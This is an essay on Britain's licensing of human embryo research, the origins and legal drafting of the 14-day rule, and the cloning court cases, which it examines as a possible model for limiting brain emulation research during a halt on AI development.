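# Britain's licensing of human embryo research, the 14-day rule, and their use as a model for governing brain emulation

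## Embryo research, its British regulator and brain emulation

Under an Act of 1990, British scientists need a licence to do research on live human embryos, and no laboratory may keep an embryo past 14 days of development. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a public body that Parliament created to oversee fertility clinics and embryo research, issues the licences. The arrangement is more than thirty years old, which makes it an obvious example to study for anyone who wants to permit a kind of research only up to a certain point.

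Brain emulation may need a similar limit. It is the attempt to reproduce a particular brain's workings in a computer, using a detailed map of its cells and connections. Some people who want governments to stop developers from building the most powerful AI systems would let emulation research continue during the halt, and they would need a way to tell where emulation ends and AI development begins.

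### The embryo's first four weeks

Development begins when a sperm fertilises an egg. The fertilised egg divides into a compact cluster of cells called the morula. At first, every cell in the morula can become any part of the embryo or of the tissues that support it. The cells then form a hollow ball, the blastocyst. Its outer layer develops into much of the placenta, and a clump of cells inside it develops into the yolk sac and the future body. In a pregnancy, all of this happens while the embryo moves from the fallopian tube into the uterus. On about day 6 or 7, the embryo begins implantation, burrowing into the lining of the uterus.

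Fertility clinics routinely keep embryos alive outside the body for up to a week, which is roughly up to this point. Embryo culture (keeping a live embryo developing outside the body) has to be more elaborate after that because the laboratory must imitate the uterus, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025).

At about day 14 or 15, a groove called the primitive streak forms in the embryo. It gives the embryo its symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, in which a single layer of cells turns into three, each the source of different organs. Scientists think that errors at this stage cause some congenital defects. The nervous system comes from the outermost layer. An embryo at 14 days has no nervous tissue. The first appears later in the third week, when a strip of the outermost layer thickens into a plate. The edges of the plate then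 rise and fuse into a tube, which closes by about the end of the fourth week. The front of the tube becomes the brain and the rest becomes the spinal cord.

Scientists have learned about the third and fourth weeks of human development mostly from indirect material: tissue from miscarriages and terminations, animal embryos, structures grown from stem cells, and old specimens. These specimens include the Carnegie Collection, begun in the late 1800s, on which embryologists based the 23 stages they still use for the first eight weeks.

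### Why researchers use embryos, and where they get them

Researchers first used human embryos to develop in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They had to find the conditions in which an egg would fertilise in a dish and grow into an embryo fit to implant, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Through later research, clinics learned to freeze and thaw embryos safely, to inject a single sperm into an egg when male infertility is the problem, and to test embryos for known genetic disorders. British researchers also used embryos to develop a technique that lets women who carry faulty mitochondrial DNA reduce the risk of passing it on. By July 2025, eight children had been born through this technique, apparently free of mitochondrial disease. Outside reproduction, researchers used embryos to create the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998.

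Most of the embryos used in research are left over from IVF. A treatment cycle often produces more embryos than the patients use, and they can donate the rest. A review of British work since 1990, commissioned by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, found 121 published studies on donated embryos and three on embryos created for research. The law allows scientists to create embryos for research only where surplus embryos cannot meet the need.

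Embryos for research are in short supply. One estimate from HFEA data puts donations between 1990 and 2019 at over 108,000, but yearly donations fell from a peak of about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. A single busy laboratory might use 300 in a year, and many embryos do not survive thawing. The fall may be due partly to a shift to stem cells and partly to the consent rules. Donors must agree to a specific, named project, so a laboratory has to pair up with a clinic, and only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit donors. In late 2025 Britain had 18 licensed projects.

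### The HFEA and the 14-day rule

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (the HFE Act) set up the HFEA on the advice of a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The authority, the first statutory body of its kind in the world, took up its powers in August 1991. It works at arm's length from the Department of Health and Social Care. The health secretary appoints its chair and members, but it makes its own licensing decisions. Most of its money comes from clinics' fees, and the rest from a government grant. Research is a small part of its work. In 2024/25 it licensed 107 fertility clinics, which it inspects along with the research laboratories.

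Under the 14-day rule, nobody may keep a human embryo in the laboratory once the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed since the start of the process that created it, whichever comes first. The HFEA cannot license an exception, though it has proposed that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. Lawyers call a rule like this a bright-line limit because an inspector can apply it without judging whether the research is worthwhile.

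### What brain emulation is

Emulating a brain takes three steps. First, technicians scan a dead brain by fixing it chemically, cutting it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing each one, usually with an electron microscope. The process destroys the brain. Second, software reconstructs the network by aligning the images and tracing every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Third, programmers give each neuron and connection equations that govern its behaviour, then run the network on a computer, preferably inside a simulated body so that its output affects its sensory input.

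A connectome does not determine what those equations should contain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the field, therefore treats recording activity in living brains as a third basic capability, alongside mapping and computing. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so recordings are needed to set the missing values and to check the result.

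They also separate emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

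Learning is the hardest thing for a brain emulation to reproduce. The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) divides the problem by timescale. The biophysics of how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds is well established. Over hours and days, connections between neurons strengthen, weaken, form and vanish through molecular processes that nobody can yet observe at single synapses in an intact brain. Most models leave out these processes, and a model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory.

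### What had been mapped and run by late 2026

Complete maps exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has about ten. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a full map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A comparable map of a female already existed, and a corrected map of the larval zebrafish brain is forthcoming. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense reconstruction in a mouse was a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and experts had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. The cost per neuron is falling fast, from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work.

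The best evidence of what a neural map can do when simulated comes from the fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and gave every neuron the same simple equations, with values from an earlier published model and no training. They put the network in a simulated body in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls, and it reached 95% of them. The figure dropped to 18% when they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and type of its connections, and to 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. The network's performance therefore depended heavily on both its specific wiring and sensory feedback from the body.

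That is still some way from reproducing a fly. One hand-written rule turned odours into nerve signals, and another turned nerve signals into steps. In tests without the body, Minnick and colleagues examined 15 pathways whose role in the living animal is known, and seven met every criterion. The escape reflex failed at its last link until they manually added an electrical connection missing from the map. One odour activated 68% of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until they weakened one class of synapse.

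These gaps are a reason to be careful when companies use the word "emulation". The startup Eon Systems says it has linked a complete emulation of a fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body and plans to do the same for a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A model can produce several fly-like behaviours without meeting the definition above.

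Simulation of larger brains is far more advanced than the mapping of them. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of human scale, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 11.2 million processor cores in Shenzhen. The network does not copy any particular person's brain. They derived it from magnetic resonance images, which cannot show synapses, and to save memory their software can regenerate connections by calculation instead of storing them.

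How long it would take to emulate a human brain is very uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, as predicting the first human emulation in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though he said he could be off by 20 to 50 years. The essay estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year or more, because tissue has to be fixed, stained and imaged, and cultured neurons take months to mature.

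### Why allow emulation during a halt on AI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has given the best-known version of the case. A comment under its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes the institute's "leading answer" to the danger, which is that countries should agree to block artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, for long enough to develop ways of enhancing human intelligence. The methods listed include "uploading", another name for emulating a person. Smarter people, or emulated ones, would then work out how to make AI safe. Emulation is attractive because an emulated person would start with a human being's values and could think faster than a human being.

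The essay on the AI transition also pairs emulation with a global moratorium, but with much more doubt. It argues that without a moratorium, AGI will arrive first and emulation will hardly matter, so most of the value of working on emulation lies in a world with a moratorium. Its author thinks such a world is unlikely and does not find emulations obviously more trustworthy than AI.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will produce partial emulations long before they can emulate a whole person. These might include an accurate long-run model of a single neuron, or the rule by which some circuit learns. Whatever makes such pieces useful for building a mind also makes them useful to AI developers, who are better placed to exploit them. On this argument, solving the whole problem would be excellent, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would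 be bad, and a partial solution is far more likely. Filling gaps in the biology with machine learning makes matters worse, because it adds ability without adding much that is human.

Some people who share the worry would not stop the whole field. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is enthusiastic about mapping the brain's wiring, especially in the regions that produce innate drives such as compassion, but fears that someone will work out the cortex's general learning method well enough to run it on a computer. The post's author replies that outsiders can seldom tell in advance which projects are safe.

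A halt on AI that allowed emulation would have to settle this and also deal with hardware. The essay on the AI transition estimates that one running human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips, which a halt on AI would presumably restrict. If the permitted and forbidden work can share methods and machines, a general promise to do only emulation gives little assurance, so somebody has to define what is permitted and check that laboratories comply.

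Britain regulates embryo research through a limit set in statute, a definition of what the limit covers, a body that judges each project, and inspectors who can enter laboratories. It also has some experience of what happens when researchers become able to reach the limit. There seems to be no published proposal to apply this system to brain emulation. Which parts would a regulator of emulation have to copy, and could they be applied to a program instead of an embryo?

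## How the limit came to be set at 14 days

The 14-day limit is older than the HFEA and began as an American proposal. In 1979, a year after the first IVF birth, the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare reported on whether the federal government should support IVF research. The board had held 11 hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). It favoured allowing some research on embryos, up to 14 days. Congress never wrote the limit into law. American scientists cannot use federal money for embryo research, and for privately funded work the 14-day limit exists only in professional guidelines.

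Britain adopted the same limit and made exceeding it a crime. The British committee that recommended this could have chosen several other limits, and its surviving papers show how it decided.

### The Warnock Committee and its question

According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the government set up the Warnock Committee in July 1982 to consider developments in human fertilisation and embryology, decide what safeguards were needed and make recommendations. Its 16 members came from a range of professions. Its post was overwhelmingly hostile. By November 1983 officials had counted eight letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. The sociologist Sarah Franklin, in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, takes these figures from committee files she found in a government repository in Lancashire in 2016.

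People who write to an inquiry are seldom typical of the public. Organisations were more evenly divided than the individuals who wrote in. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015), the legal scholar Natasha Hammond-Browning examined 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations and counted 36 against it, 33 in favour and 28 with no clear view.

Many of those who gave evidence, and some committee members, wanted to start by asking when life begins. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985), Warnock explains why she thought this settled nothing. An embryo is alive and human, but so are an egg and a sperm, and that doesn't determine how any of them should be treated. She also thought it didn't help to ask whether an embryo has rights. It had none in law, so the question could only be about moral rights, which is another way of asking how people ought to treat it. She objected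 in the same way to asking whether an embryo is a person. She thought people confer that status for legal or moral purposes, and that no test can detect it in the way that a birdwatcher can tell two species of wagtail apart.

The committee's report therefore went directly to "how it is right to treat the human embryo". The anti-abortion group LIFE objected that nobody can know how to treat a thing without knowing what it is, and the philosopher John Harris, who did not oppose embryo research, also called the approach an evasion. Hammond-Browning replies that English law had long protected foetuses without defining their moral status. She also doubts that the committee would have produced a report if it had tried to agree on a definition. Warnock's instructions were to leave abortion alone, but a definition at either extreme would have unsettled the Abortion Act 1967. Full moral status from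 fertilisation would imply repealing the Act, and no status before birth would remove the reason for its time limits.

### Choosing among the possible limits

On 9 November 1983 the committee spent a whole day on embryo experiments. Its civil servants had drawn up a list of questions, including whether to set the cut-off at five or six days (when implantation begins), 11 or 12 days (when it ends), or 14 days. They warned that the cut-offs proposed by supporters of research mostly reflected how long a laboratory could then keep an embryo alive, and were "somewhat arbitrary" because a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them.

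Members relied heavily on Anne McLaren, a biologist and the committee's most senior scientist. She explained IVF and embryo research to them at their second meeting and wrote a discussion paper for the November meeting, but nobody has been able to find the paper since. According to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, members chose the primitive streak as the basis for the limit at the November meeting. Franklin argues that their agreement depended on a distinction between the earliest stages of development and what the final report called "the embryo proper". The streak is the first sign of the part that becomes a body rather than placenta.

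Setting the limit at fertilisation would have banned embryo research. This option had the most committed supporters and the simplest argument. Britain's Catholic bishops told the committee that fertilisation produces "a human being with potential", and that it is a mistake to speak of a potential human being. The Royal College of General Practitioners objected that an embryo cannot consent, though it softened its position after the report came out.

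The argument from potential did not persuade Warnock. She wrote that an embryo will become a person only if someone puts it in a womb, and that an egg will also become a person if the right things happen to it. The comparison is imperfect, because an egg has to merge with a sperm before there is a single thing that could develop, whereas an embryo needs only a place to grow. She also pointed out that people do not usually mourn the many embryos lost naturally in the first days of pregnancy. Her opponents on the committee answered that nobody creates those embryos in order to destroy them. Warnock thought the researchers' motive, to improve human life, was a good one, but she did not claim that either side had refuted the other.

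The medical faculty at Glasgow University wanted research to stop before implantation. This has some logic, because an embryo that never implants cannot become a baby, and some supporters of research thought an embryo was merely a collection of cells until it implanted. The Association of Liberal Lawyers suspected that people who dated human life from implantation had chosen that point to leave scientists free to experiment.

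A limit at implantation also has a more practical defect. An embryo in a dish does not implant, so the law would have had to take a date from pregnancy, where implantation lasts most of a week. If Parliament had chosen its start, the law would also have stopped scientists almost exactly where they already were, since in the early 1980s nobody could culture a human embryo beyond five or six days.

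An embryo can split into identical twins for about two weeks, but this no longer seems to happen once the primitive streak has formed. The committee described the streak as the beginning of the embryo's individual development. The argument is that before the streak forms, there is no single individual who could be wronged by research.

Harris thought the twinning argument irrelevant. He argued that if potential is what matters, it is there before the primitive streak appears as much as after, and the streak only makes clear how many potential people are present. He is right that the twinning argument doesn't answer people who object to research because of the embryo's potential. It works better on people with a vaguer worry that a scientist might be doing something to *somebody*, because it gives them a reason to think this isn't happening before day 14.

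The committee noted that the nervous system starts to develop at about day 17 and suggested setting the limit a few days earlier, to be certain that no embryo in a laboratory could feel pain. The Maternity Alliance had already supported a 14-day limit partly for this reason. A strict utilitarian would ask only about pain. Warnock described Robert Edwards, one of the inventors of IVF, as a utilitarian of this kind, who thought the research was right because it helps people and embryos feel nothing.

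She rejected pain as the sole test because it would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought nobody would tolerate. Destroying an embryo also harms it, on any ordinary understanding of harm, even if it feels nothing. The pain argument does not really lead to 14 days either, because the first nervous tissue is a long way from anything that could feel. Someone who cared only about pain could have accepted a later limit, and two Scottish bodies, the Lothian Health Board and the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, did propose 21 days.

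The 14-day limit rested on more than one argument. Twinning stops being possible at about day 14, and a limit set a safety margin before the nervous system develops would fall at about the same point. The Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association had also recently adopted 14 days in their own guidelines. The bioethicist Sarah Chan, whom Hammond-Browning quotes, calls the overlap fortuitous.

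The committee could have defined the limit by the appearance of the primitive streak alone, but it chose a number of days because, as it wrote in its report, "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Warnock wrote that people's moral opinions may conflict but the law cannot, and that the law has to be "definite and unambiguous". A limit in days is also easier to check, because recognising a primitive streak takes a microscope and some training.

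The majority then recommended that a new statutory body should license each project, and that keeping an embryo past 14 days should be a criminal offence as well as a breach of the licence. All 16 members wanted the embryo to have some legal protection, but seven dissented over research. Three thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. The other four objected to creating embryos for research. Warnock wrote that the majority's case for allowing research was partly utilitarian, but that its judgement that research should stop at 14 days was "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental".

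### From report to Act, 1984 to 1990

The government published the Warnock Report in July 1984 and took six years to legislate. The Lords debated the report in October and the Commons in November. On the morning of the Commons debate, MPs presented petitions against embryo research. According to Hansard, one with 256 signatures from the Kent coast quoted the report's statement that the status of the embryo is "a matter of fundamental principle". Franklin writes that groups hoping to overturn the Abortion Act also saw an opportunity.

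When ministers invited comments, 49 organisations disagreed with the recommendations on embryo research and 35 agreed. Even some of the committee's allies disliked the limit. The Association for Spina Bifida and Hydrocephalus found it too rigid, and some family planning doctors thought it too short. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted to keep the number of days out of the statute and let ministers supervise it, which would have made it much easier to change.

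The most serious attempt at a ban came from Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP, whose Unborn Children (Protection) Bill would have outlawed experiments on IVF embryos. The Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985, but it then ran out of parliamentary time.

Scientists had assumed that the committee's report would be enough to win the argument, and the vote alarmed them. McLaren co-wrote a commentary on Powell's bill in *Nature* the following month, and the journal began to take a more active part in the debate. A campaign group called Progress set out to explain embryo research to the public and win support for it. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the debate, writes that supporters of research said little about genetic disease in the early debates but later often made it the main subject of their speeches. Meanwhile, the religious opposition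 became less united.

Supporters also began to call the embryo before the primitive streak appears a "pre-embryo", arguing that most of its cells would go on to form the placenta and membranes. Opponents, including some who were not against all research, accused them of inventing a word to make the experiments sound harmless. The biology behind the term was sound enough, but supporters were using a name to try to settle a question the committee had deliberately left open. Parliament kept the word "embryo" in the Act.

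The government took no side and put alternative clauses before Parliament, one banning research and one permitting it under licence. It gave MPs a free vote, meaning that their parties did not tell them how to vote. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research, as the Lords had already done.

Hammond-Browning credits the turnaround to the scientists' united front, which won over politicians and the public. The vote totals also fit a slightly different explanation. Fewer than half of MPs voted on Powell's bill. Between the two votes, the opponents of research lost only 45 votes, while its supporters gained almost 300. A general election took place between the votes, so we can't tell from the totals who changed their minds, but the campaign may have done more to bring sympathetic or undecided MPs in to vote than to convert opponents. A definite limit helped with this because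 an MP with doubts could vote for research and tell constituents exactly where it would stop.

### Is the number arbitrary?

People have called the limit arbitrary from the start, in at least two senses. The first is that it could have been set at a different milestone. *Eroding Lines in Embryo Research and Abortion* lists the end of implantation, the first heartbeat, the beginning of brain activity and the first awareness of pain, among others. The second is that nothing happens at day 14 that could change what it is permissible to do to an embryo.

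Matthews and colleagues reject the first charge, pointing out that both the American and the British reports gave specific reasons for 14 days. This fairly answers the claim that the committee chose the number at random, but it does not show that the reasons support 14 rather than 13 or 16. Subtracting "a few days" from 17 plainly does not single out 14.

In *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, Chan (2018) accepts that the arguments for 14 days gave some assurance that no identifiable individual existed before then, but did not imply that one existed afterwards. She doesn't think this matters, because she regards the limit as a compromise between groups who could not agree on the embryo's moral status, rather than a judgment about it. Warnock's own account in 1985 was less neutral. She wrote that up to 14 days the embryo "did not count", which is a claim about moral status, but only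 before that point. Someone can accept that claim and not know what to think about the embryo's status afterwards, and the law can still require research to stop at 14 days.

The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis may have given the best short answer to the charge of arbitrariness when it responded to the report. It did not think the objection entirely valid, but added that even if it were, "arbitrary limits are sometimes appropriate". Warnock came to defend the rule on similar grounds. In 2017, when Chan and others were calling for a new public discussion of the limit, she argued that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope, as Symons reports in *Rethinking the 14 day rule*. On this view, the law needs a limit within a reasonable range, but exactly where it falls matters less than making sure that everyone knows it and no one can argue for an exception.

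A weakness of this reply is that Parliament can amend the Act that sets the limit, so the limit is not invariable. Chan prefers to compare it to a fence that people can stand behind while they study the ground on the other side and decide whether to move it. Under either view, a scientist must stop the experiment at the limit, but the two views differ on how hard it should be for a legislature to change that limit.

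### Fixed limits and case-by-case judgement

The alternative to a fixed limit is to judge each project on its merits. Matthews and colleagues describe how this could work for research past 14 days. Scientists would have to explain why the expected knowledge justified keeping embryos for longer, and a committee would assess the proposal against published criteria, much as ethics committees already assess research on patients. The system would need explicit guidelines, committees with enough expertise and authority, and open procedures. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that different committees can reach different decisions, as existing ethics committees do.

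A fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, but case-by-case judgement can move the limit later in small steps without anyone deciding on the overall change. Suppose that a laboratory wants to keep six embryos until day 16 to find out why gastrulation fails in some pregnancies. Under the 14-day rule the application would be refused, however good the science. A committee that judged each case separately could consider it, and might well approve it. But the next laboratory would then ask for day 18 and cite the first approval, and each request would look like a small addition to what the committee had already allowed.

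More fundamentally, the fixed limit suited embryo research because people did not agree on what an embryo is worth, either on the Warnock Committee or in the country. Scientists mostly agree on how to tell whether an experiment is well designed, or whether mouse embryos would do instead, so a licensing body could judge those questions case by case. If it had also been asked to balance knowledge against the embryo's moral status, it would have had to repeat the committee's argument with every application, and the result would have depended on which members were deciding.

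The committee proposed that Parliament settle the question of values once, by setting a limit in days. A licensing body would then judge each project within that limit on matters that evidence could help to decide, such as whether the research was scientifically valid and whether it could be done without human embryos. The limit is therefore only half of the British system, and its bluntness is easier to defend because projects within it are still judged individually.

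A fixed limit also helps maintain public trust, because outsiders can easily tell whether scientists are keeping to it. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, sets out the case for compromise: research improves people's lives but cannot continue without public trust, so there is good reason to preserve that trust by accommodating opposing views as far as possible. This argument would support other compromises too. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a 2025 commentary in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has fostered, and urges care over any change. Chan, who is much more willing to see the limit move, agrees that having some limit, with political legitimacy and serious penalties behind it, mattered more than exactly where it fell.

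### Five tests for a workable limit

A clear limit is still useless if it forbids everything worth doing or if nobody can see its purpose. The history of the 14-day rule suggests five tests for a limit on any contested kind of research, including brain emulation.

1. **Does it combine an observable event with a clock?** Scientists can see the primitive streak in a dish and check for it repeatedly without disturbing the embryo, as Matthews and colleagues note. The count of days covers the embryo that develops slowly, or whose streak nobody notices. With the event alone, people could argue about what they had seen. With the clock alone, a fast-developing embryo might pass the stage that the limit was meant to prevent.

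2. **Does it mean the same thing to everyone?** A biologist, an inspector and a juror looking at the same laboratory record should reach the same answer. The Warnock Report also gave the embryo a "special status", and the Salvation Army complained that it had searched the report in vain for an explanation of the phrase. Nobody had to search for the meaning of 14 days.

3. **Can the public follow the reason for it?** The reason does not have to convince everyone, and this one never convinced Harris or the Catholic bishops. It does have to be short enough to repeat. "It could still become twins, and it has no nerves" is a reason that an MP could give at a public meeting.

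4. **Does it leave room for useful work?** Most of the research that people wanted in the 1980s, on infertility and inherited disease, needed only the first few days of development. Embryonic stem cells, which came later, also come from embryos about five days old. If the limit had fallen at day 3, scientists would have had little reason to campaign for it.

5. **Is it some distance from what is currently possible?** Laboratories in 1984 could keep an embryo alive for less than half of the permitted time. Matthews and colleagues observe that supporters of research therefore gave up almost nothing by accepting the limit, while opponents gave up the ban they wanted. The British Humanist Association saw the same fact as an objection. A limit within reach would obstruct legitimate research, it argued, and one out of reach would be irrelevant now and might do harm later, because its authors would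 have set it in ignorance. The objection underrates what the distance achieved in 1990, when MPs could agree on a limit that would not stop anyone's current experiment. But the association was right that the advantage would not last. In 2015 Hammond-Browning could still write that there were no serious calls to extend the limit. The following year two laboratories grew embryos almost to day 14.

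## What the law counts as an embryo

The HFE Act sets out what the 14-day limit applies to and when the counting starts. The counting rule has needed only one small correction since 1990, but the definition of an embryo has caused much more trouble because scientists keep making things that its drafters did not foresee.

### The definition and the clock

Section 1 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as amended, defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". The definition is circular, so in practice it relies on the ordinary meaning of the word. It includes an egg that is being fertilised or is in "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo", so a scientist needs a licence from the start of that process. The Act governs embryos only outside the body, so it does not cover pregnancy or abortion.

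Section 3 forbids anyone to create, keep or use an embryo without a licence, with narrow exceptions for keeping or using one in fertility treatment. Section 3(3)(a) bars the HFEA from licensing anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears.

The number 14 first appears in section 3(4). The count starts at one on the day that someone sets off the process that creates the embryo, and the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of day 14. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because it treats something as true whether or not it is. An abnormal embryo that never forms a streak is legally treated as having formed one by the end of the fourteenth day, so photographs showing no streak would not be a defence.

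Time in storage does not count towards the 14 days. If a clinic mixes an egg and sperm on 2 March 2026, freezes the embryo five days later, and stores it until the patients donate it to a laboratory, the count pauses while the embryo is in storage.

| Date | Event | Days used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The clinic mixes egg and sperm | 1 |
| 7 March 2026 | The clinic freezes the embryo | 6 |
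| 8 March 2026 to 31 August 2029 | The embryo is in storage | 6 |
| 1 September 2029 | The laboratory thaws it | 7 |
| 8 September 2029 | Last lawful day, if no streak has appeared | 14 |

Without freezing, the last lawful day would have been 15 March 2026. The Act has no rule for parts of a day, so the table counts the days of freezing and thawing as full days, as a cautious laboratory would. Embryologists usually call the day of fertilisation day 0, so the legal period ends with their day 13. Freezing pauses the count but does not reset it. Once the limit has passed, nobody may keep the embryo, even in a freezer, because "keeping" in the Act includes storage.

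Ministers can alter some of this by regulations, without a new Act. Two of their main powers let them add things to the definition of an embryo, as long as these contain no non-human DNA, and forbid keeping embryos in particular circumstances. Only Parliament can take anything out of the definition or lengthen the 14-day limit.

### Cloned embryos

The original *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defined an embryo more narrowly, as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". This described IVF embryos well, and they were what Parliament had in mind.

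Cell nuclear replacement produces an embryo without fertilisation. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, inserts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and prompts the egg to divide. The embryo is a clone of whoever supplied the body cell. Scientists developed the technique in animals during the 1990s, and some hoped to use it to make stem cells that matched a patient.

Parliament tried to rule out cloning in 1990, but its ban did not cover the method that scientists went on to develop. Section 3(3)(d) barred the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of a cell of an *embryo*. *Never mind the law on cloning*, published by the British fertility and genetics charity Progress Educational Trust, points out that the later method puts the new nucleus into an *egg*.

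The Pro-Life Alliance, a small anti-abortion party, took the matter to court in 2001. Its campaigner Bruno Quintavalle argued that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act because no fertilisation had taken place, and that the HFEA therefore had no authority to license cloning research. Mr Justice Crane agreed on 15 November in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001).

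The ruling was a victory for opponents of cloning, but it also weakened the controls on cloning. If cloned embryos were outside the Act, the HFEA could not license work on them, and nobody needed a licence to do it. There was also no clear legal barrier to putting a cloned embryo into a womb.

The government appealed and rushed a Bill to Parliament, which the Lords debated on 26 November, 11 days after the ruling, according to Hansard. The resulting Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The health minister Hazel Blears explains in Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* that the government chose these words to fill the gap left by the 1990 definition. The Act did not regulate research. For about nine weeks, from the ruling until the Court of Appeal reversed it in January 2002, a laboratory could have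 cloned human embryos without anyone's permission. All three appeal judges sided with the government, Mayor reported in *UK Court of Appeal agrees CNR clones are embryos*.

The case ended in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, with *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Five judges held that the Act covered cloned embryos. They read the words about fertilisation as fixing when the HFEA's control begins, not how an embryo must be created. Lord Steyn treated the Act as "always speaking", meaning that a court should apply it to present conditions unless Parliament was dealing with some exceptional, particular problem. Lord Bingham said the court's task was to give effect to Parliament's purpose within the permissible bounds of interpretation. Parliament had wanted to control live human embryos in laboratories, and it would have made little sense to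 leave one kind unregulated.

The ban in section 3(3)(d) did not extend to cloning with eggs, so the HFEA could license it for research. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objects that Parliament knew about cloning in 1990, disliked it, and had plainly meant to ban it. The objection has some merit, because the judges read the definition generously and the ban literally, and so allowed research that the Parliament of 1990 had apparently tried to prevent. But if the definition did require fertilisation, as the campaigners maintained, the Act did not cover cloned embryos at all, which is even harder to reconcile with a Parliament that wanted to ban them.

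The ruling left the 14-day limit with no obvious starting point for cloned embryos. Under the 1990 wording, the 14 days ran from "the day when the gametes are mixed", and cloning does not involve mixing gametes (eggs and sperm). A scientist would still have had to stop when the primitive streak appeared.

Parliament dealt with both problems in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which amended the 1990 Act from October 2009. It took fertilisation out of the definition and counted the 14 days from the day the process of creating the embryo begins. It also replaced the ban on one cloning technique with a rule that only an embryo made from an egg from ovaries and sperm from testes, with no alteration to its DNA, may be placed in a womb. Regulations can make an exception to prevent mitochondrial disease. A new method of cloning would not get round this rule, because the rule doesn't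 depend on the method used.

A campaigner who opposed the research exposed that the definition was too narrow. Fixing it took almost eight years, with an emergency Act, rulings by three courts and a second Act.

### Embryos that are partly animal

Human eggs are scarce, so some scientists wanted to put human nuclei into animal eggs. The resulting embryo has a human nucleus, but its mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, come from the animal. It is unclear whether this is a "live human embryo". Judges had dealt with clones by asking what Parliament wanted to control, but that approach helps less here because there is no natural point at which a mixture stops being human.

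The 1990 Act required a licence for mixing human eggs or sperm with those of an animal. But a nucleus from a skin cell is neither, so this provision, like the ban on cloning, applied only to a technique that scientists no longer needed.

The 2007 *Fifth Report* of the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology describes the HFEA's difficulties in interpreting its remit. An application must go to the HFEA's licence committee if it falls within that remit. When an application involved a new kind of embryo, the HFEA therefore had to decide first whether the application was within its remit, knowing that someone might challenge the decision in court.

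Parliament's solution in 2008 was section 4A, which created a separate category, the "human admixed embryo". It has five kinds:

- embryos made by putting human nuclei or cells into animal eggs or cells
- embryos made from a human egg and animal sperm, or the reverse
- human embryos with added animal DNA
- human embryos with added animal cells
- any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, if the animal DNA is "not predominant"

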